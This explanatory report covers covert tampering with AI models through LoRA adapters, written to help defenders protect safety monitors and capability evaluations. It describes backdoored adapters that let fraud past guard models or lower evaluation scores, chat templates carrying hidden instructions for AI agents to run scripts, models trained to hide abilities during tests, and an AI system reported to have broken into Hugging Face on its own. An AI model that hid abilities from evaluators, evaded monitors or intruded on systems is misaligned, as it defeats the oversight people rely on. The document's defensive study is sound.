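# Covert Tampering with AI Models through Small Adapters: Protecting Safety Monitors and Evaluations

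## What adapters are and how they change a model's abilities

An adapter is a small file of numbers that changes what a large AI model does when the two run together. Developers like adapters because training one takes far less computing than retraining the large model, and because a company can use one copy of that model, called the base model, with dozens of adapters for different jobs.

Adapters also give an attacker a small, convenient place to tamper, which could undermine two common safeguards. A safety monitor is a model that reads another system's inputs or outputs and flags harmful ones, and a tampered adapter could make it miss content it should flag. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and developers use the results in deciding whether to release the model and under what restrictions. A tampered adapter on the model being tested could make those results false. How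 a defender might notice the tampering depends on what an adapter consists of and how it acts on the base model.

### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, most of which are arranged in tables called matrices. Text enters the model as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies those lists by its matrices and passes the result on, until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. An ability such as speaking French or solving chemistry problems depends on many weights together, so nobody can tell what a model can do just by reading its weights file.

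Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights until its predictions fit a large body of examples. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training on narrower material. The simplest form adjusts every weight and produces a new model as large as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, that meant storing another 350 gigabytes for every task.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this, and it is now the commonest kind of adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. They left the original weights as they were and trained only a correction. For a single weight matrix, in the notation of Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, the formula is

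y = W₀h + (α/r)BAh

Here h is the list of d_in numbers entering the matrix, and y is the list of d_out numbers leaving it. W₀ is the base model's own matrix, with d_out rows and d_in columns, and it stays fixed. A and B are the adapter. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is a small whole number that the trainer picks, and α is a constant that scales the correction.

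In the second term, A first reduces h to r numbers, and B then expands them back to full width. The model scales the result by α/r and adds it to the base matrix's output. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

An adapter holds far fewer numbers than the matrix it modifies. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the matrix. In general, the adapter needs r(d_in + d_out) numbers for a matrix of d_in × d_out. A full adapter repeats this pair at many places in the model. Hu and colleagues reduced the file for GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred customised versions took about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public site for sharing models, gives an adapter size of 6.3 megabytes for a model with 350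 million weights.

Because the middle of the formula is narrow, an adapter with rank 16 and 4,096 inputs is unaffected by at least 4,080 independent directions in h, which A maps to zero. *LoRAtorio* (2025), a paper on combining adapters, builds on the related idea that an adapter does very little on inputs unlike its training material, so the combined model behaves much like the base model. This is only a tendency, because training may make the adapter respond to directions that nearly every input contains. It matters for security because it helps explain how an adapter can change a model's behaviour in one kind of situation and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

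A small adapter can have a large effect on a model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on several open models. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and training rewards the right ones, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. This is because a right-or-wrong reward supplies only about one bit of information per attempt. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has 3 million numbers in which to store them.

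In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller adapter. Using a modified form of LoRA, they trained just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, and raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. The size of that gain is uncertain, because a second experiment in the paper uses a baseline from earlier work that starts the same model at 88.2%, and the base model may have been trained on similar problems. Still, the model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, compared with 55.2% when every weight was trained. The 26 bytes probably drew out an ability that the base model largely had already. Even so, the result means that defenders have a poor guide to what an adapter file can do if they look only at its size.

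### Attaching, swapping and merging

On disk, an adapter usually consists of a weights file, a short configuration file and perhaps a description. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the configuration can record the type of adapter, the rank, α, the matrices it modifies and the name of the base model. Loading strictly requires only the type and the list of matrices. The weights file does not include the name the adapter runs under, and whoever loads the adapter can choose a new one. An optional field in the configuration lists layers that the trainer retrained in full alongside the adapter, and an inspector should check that field before assuming that every change is low-rank.

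The simplest way to use an adapter is to attach it while the model loads. The software finds the base model's name in the configuration, loads that model and adds the adapter on top. This arrangement is the easiest for an inspector to examine, because the base model and the adapter are separate files, the adapter's matrices A and B can be read directly, and the inspector can put the same question to the model with the adapter on and with it off. However, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains, a model can hold several adapters in memory with only some of them active, so finding an adapter on the machine does not prove that it is in use. The software has a command that lists the active ones.

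An operator can also swap adapters while a server is running. Hugging Face's *Hotswapping adapters* describes a function that replaces one adapter's weights with another's but keeps the old name. vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, has a similar option. It can also choose an adapter for each request, so two people using the same server at once may get answers from different models, and it can fetch an adapter from a remote site when a request names one it has not loaded. vLLM's manual page, *LoRA Adapters*, gives a security warning about loading adapters at runtime and restricts the practice in production to "an isolated, fully trusted environment". An inspector can query a vLLM server for a list of each adapter's name, file location and base model, but the list shows only what is loaded at that moment. An adapter's weights may change after inspection while its name stays the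 same, and only a log of every load, with a fingerprint of the contents, would show the change.

The third way is to merge the adapter into the base model. The operator computes W = W₀ + (α/r)BA once for each matrix and saves the result as an ordinary model. Merged models run slightly faster, so there are legitimate reasons to merge. The saved file is full-sized and contains no A, B or adapter configuration, so there is no adapter to switch off. Someone who still has the adapter can undo the merge by subtraction, as Hu and colleagues point out. Someone who has only the merged model needs an exact copy of the base model. Subtracting it gives the change to each matrix, which has a rank no higher than r, apart from rounding errors. Merging therefore leaves traces. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices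 with very different internal structure. But the traces are harder to use after merging. Obidov and Guo report that merging dilutes the signs of hidden behaviour and that detectors perform worse on the merged model as a result.

### Removing, weakening, hiding and adding an ability

A capability-altering adapter removes, weakens, hides or adds an ability, either always or only under some condition. A model that translates Polish well might lose that ability when an adapter is attached, and produce gibberish for every Polish text. A weakened model might solve 60 of 100 programming exercises where it previously solved 80. If an ability is hidden under some condition, a monitor might flag fraudulent e-mails reliably except when they concern one subject that an attacker has picked. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) describes adapters that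 add an ability by teaching a model invented programming languages. An AI agent attaches these adapters when a task calls for them.

A small loss of ability can be hard to distinguish from random variation between test runs. Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, trained adapters to classify financial headlines and checked whether the model's general abilities suffered. A larger model supplied the training labels, some with its written reasoning. Adapters trained on the labels alone barely changed the model's general abilities, so specialising a model need not damage it. The researchers also ran the unmodified base model three times on a test of 198 hard science questions, and it scored 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5%. With that much variation, a defender couldn't detect an adapter that lowered the score by five points from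 a single run.

A test score does not show whether an ability has been erased or only hidden. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish removing an ability from suppressing it, which leaves it in the model, where a determined user can bring it out. They argue that most current methods only suppress. For example, a model trained to refuse certain requests still has the knowledge it would need to answer them.

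In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction on models of 800 million weights that all performed badly on a sensitive field such as virology. They gave each model a little extra training on 512 passages from that field. Models that had never seen the material in their original training stayed poor at it. A model that had learned the material, and had then gone through a procedure meant to make it forget, recovered most of what it had lost. The test imitates an attacker with limited resources, and the researchers expect that much more data would give some of the ability even to a model that had never had it.

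An adapter leaves the base weights W₀ unchanged, so any ability it removes from the combined model remains intact in the base model and returns when the adapter is detached. A low test score with such an adapter attached is therefore accurate for the combined model but badly misleading about the base model. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to hide abilities during tests, in order to try out ways of detecting this.

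### Honest reasons to alter an ability

Developers have good reasons to remove a model's abilities or put conditions on them, so an altered ability is not by itself a sign of attack. Some of the techniques they use look much like tampering from the outside.

An inoculation adapter is deliberately trained on an unwanted trait to keep a second adapter from learning it. This is useful because training data often teaches wanted and unwanted traits together. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone. They attach it, hold it fixed, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts little pressure on the second to learn it. They then discard the first adapter and deploy only the second. In one experiment, they trained on French text in a letter-shifting cipher,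 aiming for a model that could speak French but not write the cipher. The inoculated models learned some French without reliably picking up the cipher. The older technique of asking for the unwanted trait in the training prompt did not prevent models from learning the cipher. The new method did better on average across nine experiments, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show by how much. A defender who found the first adapter undocumented on a developer's disk could reasonably mistake it for a tool for tampering with models.

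Another motive is to give sensitive knowledge only to people who have a legitimate need for it. Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and working with Anthropic, add small extra modules to each layer during the model's original training, one per sensitive field. Virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights, so the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The operator can then remove the module from the public version and keep it for a vetted laboratory. The modules are part of the model from the start of training, so they are not LoRA adapters, but the team used LoRA as a comparison.

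They scored performance by how far through its training an ordinary model, trained on everything, had reached the same level. In a small trial on children's stories, a topic whose module stayed in place scored 0.99, almost equal to the ordinary model. A topic whose module they had removed scored 0.61, close to the 0.65 of a model that had never seen such stories. In the main comparison, on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, adapters on top of a base model without the sensitive material did about as well as modules. The adapters did worse when several were active at once, and when half the training data lacked labels, because unlabelled sensitive text went into the base model. With half the labels missing, the fields meant to be removed scored 0.85 with LoRA and 0.60 with modules, where lower is better. This is early work on models of up to 5 billion weights, and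 Roland and colleagues note in a blog post that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) pursues the same aim with ordinary LoRA. An organisation trains one adapter per level of access, for example one that reveals confidential details and one that masks them. A secret token in the request determines which adapter the model uses. Mechanically, this is a hidden ability that a secret input switches on. It differs from an attack because the organisation chose the condition and can audit it.

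Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control as a goal separate from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment, they say, depends on context. The same question may be fine in a classroom and dangerous elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control would set limits that hold in every context. One objection is that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, so a hard limit on dangerous knowledge would also remove some useful knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues also grant that no existing method enforces such limits perfectly, so they propose combining several imperfect layers, in the training data, in the weights and around the deployed system. If developers move in this direction, models with missing or conditional abilities will become common, and defenders will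 have to ask whether a model's owner knows of the change and intended it.

### Backdoors and how to read a detector's score

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. The trigger may be a word or phrase, a topic, a date mentioned in the conversation, or several elements that must occur together. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Obidov and Guo consider the case that matters most for adapters, in which a sound base model from an established organisation is combined with one of the thousands of adapters that strangers have put online.

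Conditional behaviour can also arise without an attacker. Riché and colleagues found that the older prompting technique often leaves the unwanted trait in the model, and that prompts resembling the one from training bring it back. They call these "surprising backdoors". Such a backdoor is a real fault, but it doesn't by itself show that someone tampered with the model.

Backdoor detectors generally give each adapter, or each input, a suspicion score. The usual measure of their quality is the AUC, the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.0. Suppose a detector gives four backdoored adapters scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first two backdoored adapters score higher than all five harmless ones, the third scores higher than four, and the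 last scores higher than three. The backdoored adapter therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of one backdoored and one harmless adapter, which gives an AUC of 0.85.

To use the detector, the defender has to choose a threshold score above which to flag adapters. The AUC doesn't determine that choice, because it is 0.85 whatever the threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, the detector catches three of the four bad adapters but also flags one of the five harmless ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, is therefore 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces that rate to zero, but the detector then catches only two of the four bad adapters.

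When backdoored adapters are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If ten of 10,000 adapters have backdoors, a detector that catches nine of them and has a false-positive rate of 1% will also flag about 100 harmless adapters, so only about one alarm in twelve will be real.

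## Deciding which kinds of tampering to guard against

Checking an adapter takes time, and where tampering is rare, most alarms will be false. A defender therefore has to decide which attacks are worth looking for before choosing any tests. Security engineers do this by writing a threat model, a short account of who might attack a system, how they would get in and what they would want. A threat model for an adapter has to cover who could supply or replace the file, how they would do it, which system depends on the adapter, and whether the change would act all the time or only when a trigger appears.

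### What goes into a threat model

The possible attackers include whoever made the adapter. This is often a stranger who uploaded it to a hub, a public site for sharing models, but it may be a contractor who trained it to order. Employees who can write to the server's storage could replace the file later, and so could an intruder who stole one of their passwords. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting the most advanced AI models from secret changes, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) also include misaligned AI agents, meaning agents with goals their developers did not intend. AI companies already use their models to write code and want them to do research too, so such an agent would have many chances to tamper with its successor. An agent with permission to install software could also swap an adapter, using the same commands as a human engineer.

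Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, and rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. They leave criminals who want money off their main list, reasoning that ransomware or stealing a model's weights would pay better than tampering. This is plausible for the advanced models they write about, but less convincing for a monitor that screens messages for fraud, because a fraudster who can make the monitor miss certain messages earns money directly. An organisation should start its own list of likely attackers by asking who would gain if the model it wants to protect failed.

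Each of these people needs a route to the model. An uploader only has to publish the file and wait for someone to use it. Someone who gets into the uploader's account can change the file and keep its name. On the defender's own server, an attacker could hot-swap the adapter or merge a harmful one into the base model. An attacker can also put misleading examples into public data, which an honest trainer then uses without knowing. A defender who only checks whether the supplier is honest will miss this last route.

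The attacker's goal depends on the target. Someone tampering with a safety monitor usually wants to get harmful content through, but could also cause so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention. Someone might tamper with an AI judge, a model that grades other systems' work, to raise the grades of one company's product or to approve whatever one agent does. Tampering with a model under evaluation could lower its score on a dangerous ability, which could lead to release with fewer restrictions. The developer that handed over the model may benefit from this, so an evaluator has to treat the developer as a possible attacker.

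The last question is whether the effect is constant or triggered and, if it is triggered, who supplies the trigger. An attacker who tampers with an ordinary chatbot usually relies on users to type the trigger. The attacker can improve the odds by choosing a phrase that people often use for the task, or by hiding the trigger in documents that users ask the model to read. A monitor is much easier to trigger because it reads text that may come from attackers, so the attacker can write the trigger into the message they want the monitor to let through.

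### How adapters from strangers spread

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains why an attacker might prefer an adapter to a whole model. Few people would download a language model from a stranger when well-known companies give theirs away. Users are more willing to take an adapter from a stranger because it is small, quick to try and often specialised for a task that those companies' models do less well.

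The researchers also counted adapters on Hugging Face, where a search for "LoRA" returned more than 36,000 results. In May 2025, they found 4,543 shared adapters for four popular base models, with counts ranging from 848 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 1,909 for Llama-2-7b. Between 92% and 96% of each model's adapters were LoRAs. These figures are a year and a half old, and they count files, not users. They also leave out adapters shared in semi-private groups, such as those of people who use models to play fictional characters. Many of these users run the model on their own computers, where no service provider monitors for harmful output.

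The paper's main experiment tests how easily an attacker could supply this market. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter on hidden behaviour alone, then combined it with useful adapters made for other purposes. Combining them took only arithmetic on the weights, with no further training for each new task. The table gives average results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one of the methods they chose.

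| Type of test | Score with the useful adapter alone | Score after adding the backdoor | Triggered tests that showed the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| Medical questions | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Programming | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |

The base model scored only 70.4% on the common-sense tests without any adapter, so someone who tried the tampered adapter would see a large improvement and might well recommend it to others. But the programming score fell by almost ten points, which a careful user could notice by comparing it with the original adapter's score. The attack was also less reliable on a second base model, from Mistral, where the hidden behaviour appeared in 73% of triggered common-sense tests. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that the results hold for kinds of hidden behaviour they did not test.

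This means that good performance and many downloads are poor evidence that an adapter is safe. It also means that the same source may release several malicious adapters, so a defender who finds one should look for others from that source, including those advertised for unrelated jobs.

*The Philosopher's Stone*, a 2025 security conference paper by Dong, Xue and colleagues, also showed that an adapter can carry hidden behaviour and remain attractive to users. They worked with models of up to 33 billion weights and assumed an attacker who had only consumer graphics cards. When triggered, their adapters made the model give false information of the attacker's choosing. In one test, a model with access to a computer's tools downloaded a harmless stand-in for malware in up to 86% of attempts. GPT-4 and human raters judged the adapters' ordinary answers about as good as those of clean adapters,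 or better. None of the three defences that the researchers tried was fully effective.

The two teams differ on how well the useful ability survives. When Liu and colleagues applied one of Dong's methods to many adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average common-sense score fell to 80.9%, compared with 84.7% for their own method. On the Mistral model, Dong's method damaged programming ability less than theirs. An attacker may therefore have to try several methods before finding one that does little visible harm. The researchers in both studies planted the backdoors themselves, so the results show what an attacker could do, but not how often such attacks happen.

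### What has turned up on model hubs

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a malware scan of every public model on Hugging Face, run on 26 November 2026 by Malspark, an open-source security project. The scan covered 3,273,389 repositories, the folders in which people publish models, and found five malicious ones. People had downloaded these five a total of 2,428 times by the next day, though one person may account for several downloads. All five used GGUF, a common file format for running models on personal computers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 of them was malicious.

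Two of the five files contained a Windows program that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. The program was stored after the end of the model's weights, in a part of the file that the loading software doesn't read. The attacker also changed the chat template, a short program supplied with a model that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The change made the model ask users to run a command that would start the hidden program. In the other three repositories, when a certain phrase appeared, the template inserted an instruction, hidden from users, for AI agents to download and run a script.

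The malicious behaviour came from the templates and the extra program, not from training. Malspark's tool looks for suspicious templates and surplus data, and cleans a file by rebuilding it with the weights unchanged. A backdoor trained into those weights would still be in the cleaned file. The five malicious repositories therefore can't be used to estimate how many backdoored models or adapters are on the site.

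The attacks still matter for an adapter threat model because models in other formats also come with chat templates, usually in a separate file. An attacker could use a template to add hidden instructions to a guard model's input and change its verdicts, without touching the base model or the adapter. The threat model should therefore cover every file in a download. The attacker in the Windows program case uploaded the models first and changed the templates days later, so an inspection on the first day would have missed the final step. Copies can also remain available after the original is removed. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that Ollama, another service for distributing models, still offered one of the files, on a page showing 173 downloads.

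Other recent cases also involved ordinary malware. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported that Pluto Security had discovered mass impersonation of known models. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network and mined cryptocurrency for the attacker when people ran it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog found in November, in which an AI agent published a fake model that stole passwords and keys. The first machine it stole from was the agent's own. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. These cases fit Banerjee and Aarne's view that criminals who want money have easier options than changing what a model has learned.

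A news search in early December 2026 found no confirmed case of a backdoored adapter in real use. Dong and colleagues had earlier searched a platform for reporting security flaws, on Hugging Face's advice, and also found none. Security companies still treat the threat as real. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such risks.

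The closest known case involves a whole model rather than an adapter. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its widely used R1 model on that text, which created a backdoor that let users get around the model's safety restrictions.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that backdoored adapters are rare. Malspark's scan could not have found them, and ordinary use would seldom reveal them, because a monitor that misses something raises no alarm to prompt an investigation. Backdoored adapters may well be much rarer than ordinary malware, but nobody has the data to say how rare.

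Openly altered models make covert tampering harder to find. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site held more than 6,500 models tagged with words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their tendency to refuse harmful requests. In November, Harabor, Ye and colleagues put the number with "abliterated" in their names at over 9,000 in *Ghost Hunt*. These models are supposed to differ from their originals, so a difference in the weights would not look suspicious. Harabor and colleagues ask how a user could tell if someone had also added a backdoor.

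A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to two other entries in the list of attackers, the intruder and the AI agent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a system of AI agents reached several internal groups of servers and took credentials for the company's services, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. According to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), a model OpenAI was testing had carried out the attack on its own.

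Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that a company may find no unauthorised change even though the intruder had the access needed to make one. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models probably lacked the ability and the independence to tamper with other models. The July incident does not prove them wrong, because nobody has shown that the agents tried. But an AI agent got inside the company that stores many of the world's shared adapters, so anyone who leaves AI agents out of a threat model now needs a good reason.

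### Is lost ability easy to notice?

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on models into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect because performance monitoring and benchmarks will show the loss of capability. They rank poisoned training data first among the ways to attack a model and direct changes to the weights much lower, because they consider weight changes easy to detect too. If both judgements applied to adapters, a defender could largely ignore adapters that alter capability and concentrate on training data.

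The claim about sabotage holds for a large loss that is always present, because a guard model that stops recognising fraud altogether will fail the first test anyone gives it. But a loss that appears only on certain inputs can go unnoticed. Suppose a guard model normally catches 950 of 1,000 fraudulent messages in a test. An attacker adds an adapter that makes it miss every fraudulent message on one subject, and only five of the 1,000 are about that subject. The guard model now catches about 945. Using a new set of 1,000 messages would typically change the result by about seven through chance alone, so the drop is too small to stand out.

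Liu and colleagues came close to testing this. One of the hidden behaviours they planted was refusing to answer, which a user would experience as a loss of ability. With one method, the model refused in 92% of triggered tests, but its ordinary common-sense score fell to 76%. Another method kept that score at 84.5% but produced refusals in only 41% of triggered tests. An attacker who wants a reliable trigger may have to accept a lower ordinary score. But 76% was still above the base model's 70.4%, so a user without the original adapter's results would have had little reason to worry.

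Benchmarks can also fail to reveal tampering when the performance loss is constant, if the attacker wanted a low score. In an evaluation of dangerous abilities, the evaluator may not know what score to expect, and may gladly accept a low one as the model's natural limit. To suspect tampering, the evaluator would need an independent reason to expect a higher score, such as results for the base model.

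The disagreement is partly about words. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking, then fails to engage the target. This is a triggered loss of ability, but they class it as a backdoor, which in their scheme is a form of subversion rather than sabotage. They agree that backdoors are hard to detect, so their reassurance about sabotage is best read as applying only to constant losses of ability. A defender who takes "sabotage" to cover every loss of ability will underestimate the triggered ones.

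Their low ranking of weight changes is harder to apply to adapters. Their two examples are pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and adding random noise. Zeros are easy to find in a file. Noise makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and a developer who recorded its performance throughout training would see the sudden drop. A trained adapter instead makes a coordinated change, and its trainer can choose examples that preserve ordinary performance, as the common-sense and medical results in *LoRATK* show. Someone who downloads an adapter also usually has no training records to compare it with.

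Banerjee and Aarne do worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. They recommend digital signatures as a defence. Swapping in a malicious adapter has much the same effect and involves a far smaller file, so it should rank with model swaps rather than with pruning and noise.

Adapters also weaken their distinction between outsiders and insiders. They consider the later stages of training hard to poison from outside, because most of the data is private and an attacker would usually need access to the company. But the person who trains an adapter for a hub chooses all of its data. An organisation that uses a downloaded adapter lets a stranger carry out the last stage of its model's training, with control over the data that an outsider could otherwise get only by breaking in.

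Their ranking may still be right for the organisations they had in mind, because their report covers only the most advanced models, whose developers train their own weights and keep detailed records. These developers are exposed to poisoned text from the internet but may never load an outsider's adapter. For an organisation that does load one, the person who trained it belongs near the top of the ranking.

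### An example: a guard model with a downloaded adapter

A hypothetical online bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers. A guard model reads every incoming message and flags attempted fraud. The guard's base model comes from an established developer, but the adapter that teaches it to recognise fraud comes from a hub account that nobody at the bank knows. The server downloads the adapter again by name at every restart. Two engineers and an outside contractor can change the server's settings, and an AI coding agent installs routine updates.

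The bank first considers the harm each kind of failure would do. A false alarm delays a customer, and many of them might lead staff to turn the guard off, while a missed fraud costs money at once. Fraudsters gain most from misses, and they write the messages that the guard reads, so the bank's main concern is an adapter that lets fraud through on a trigger. A trigger that is rare in ordinary messages is still a risk, because a fraudster who knows it can put it in every message, even if only one fraudulent message in 200 would normally contain it.

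The bank then goes through the people who could bring this about.

| Who | Route | Effect | Priority and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown uploader | Publishes an adapter with a backdoor | Fraud gets through on a trigger | High: needs no access to the bank, and ordinary tests may show nothing |
| Thief of the uploader's password, or intruder at the hub | Changes the file but keeps its name | Any effect, from the next restart | High for as long as the server downloads the adapter by name |
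| Engineer or contractor | Loads a different adapter on the running server | Fraud gets through, perhaps only for a few hours | Medium: few people, but they may know the bank's tests |
| AI coding agent | Swaps the adapter during an update | Fraud gets through, or the agent's own actions go unflagged | Medium, but high if the guard also watches the agent |
| Someone who poisons public data on fraud | An honest uploader trains on the data | Fraud gets through on a trigger | Medium: the attacker cannot be sure who will use the data |
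| Vandal | Publishes an adapter that recognises little fraud | The guard misses most fraud all the time | Low: a short test with known examples would show it |

These priorities are judgements, and another bank might reasonably order them differently. If the bank writes down its reasons, colleagues can challenge the priorities and see when to revise them. For instance, the coding agent moves up the list if the bank later lets it make payments and has the guard check them.

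For some entries, the bank can change the system instead of running a test. The bank can save its own copy of the adapter and load only that, which stops later changes at the hub from reaching the server. It can also take away the coding agent's permission to change adapters. Neither measure helps if the adapter already contained a backdoor when the bank first downloaded it. To guard against that, the bank has to examine the weights and test the guard's behaviour, especially on subjects that a fraudster might use as a trigger.

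The bank should also record its assumptions. In this example, it trusts the base model and assumes that its copy matches the developer's. If it plans to run other adapters alongside this one, it should add them to the threat model, because adapters may behave differently together than they do alone. It also needs to judge how much each attacker knows about its defences. An uploader probably knows nothing about this bank but can test a file against any published detector before releasing it. The contractor may know exactly which tests the bank runs, so the bank should keep some of them secret from everyone who can change the server.

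If the bank trains its own adapter, it no longer has to guard against the unknown uploader, the vandal or the thief of the uploader's password. The engineers, the contractor and the coding agent remain possible attackers, and some of them may now be able to change the training data as well. If the bank uses public examples of fraud, poisoned data becomes the main route for an outsider, as in Banerjee and Aarne's ranking.

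## Verifying who made an adapter and whether it was changed

If the bank loads only its own saved copy of the fraud adapter, it needs to know whether the file on the server is still the one it saved and whether that file came from the right supplier. Software distributors have long handled both problems with hashes and digital signatures, and more recently with public logs, all of which work on adapters.

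### Hashes, signatures and transparency logs

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one bit of one weight changes about half the bits of the hash, so the old and new hashes look unrelated. An attacker who wanted a different adapter with the same hash would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, which no computer could do.

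The bank can record the adapter's hash when it first saves the file and compare it at every restart. But *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a matching hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded them. It can't show that the original bytes were the right ones. If an intruder at the hub replaced the adapter before the bank's first download, the bank has recorded the hash of the intruder's file. A hash printed on the hub's page is little help, because an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the hash too.

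A digital signature connects the hash to a signer. The signer has a private key, kept secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. A program uses the private key to sign the hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a different file. Some tools use one shared secret to both sign and check, which is simpler but weaker. *Modelstamp* (2026), which describes a tool with this option, notes that anyone who holds the secret can also authenticate a replacement file.

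Even with signatures, the bank has to know that a public key belongs to the supplier, and a thief who steals the private key can sign anything. Transparency logs, which are public lists that allow entries to be added but not removed, help with both problems. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Certificate authorities now record the certificates they issue in public logs, where a website's owner can spot one that nobody requested. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, came after the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds.

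A supplier who checks a log can see whether a thief has signed an adapter in the supplier's name. The log doesn't prevent the signing, though, and many suppliers may never check it. A log also makes it harder to give one customer an altered file, because everyone can see which version the supplier signed.

The log's operator can prove that the log contains an entry without sending the whole list. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. A verifier can check an entry by recomputing the root from that entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. For a log of about a million entries, the verifier needs 20 of these hashes at 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. If the operator altered an old entry, the root would change, and anyone who had kept a record of the log could notice.

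### Signing and checking an adapter

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes it as a list of files with their hashes and one signature over the whole list. A supplier who signed an adapter in this format using Sigstore would carry out the first four steps below, and the bank would carry out the fifth.

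1. The supplier gathers every file that belongs to the adapter: the weights, the configuration, the description and any chat template.
2. The signing program computes a hash of each file and writes the names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. The supplier logs in to an existing account, for example with Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this account to a freshly made pair of keys. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes. The program signs the manifest, after which nobody needs the private key again.
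4. The program sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log and receives a proof that the log contains them. It saves all of this in one signature file, which the supplier publishes with the adapter.
5. The bank downloads everything and tells the checking program which account it expects to have signed. The program checks the certificate, the signature and the log entry, then recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest.

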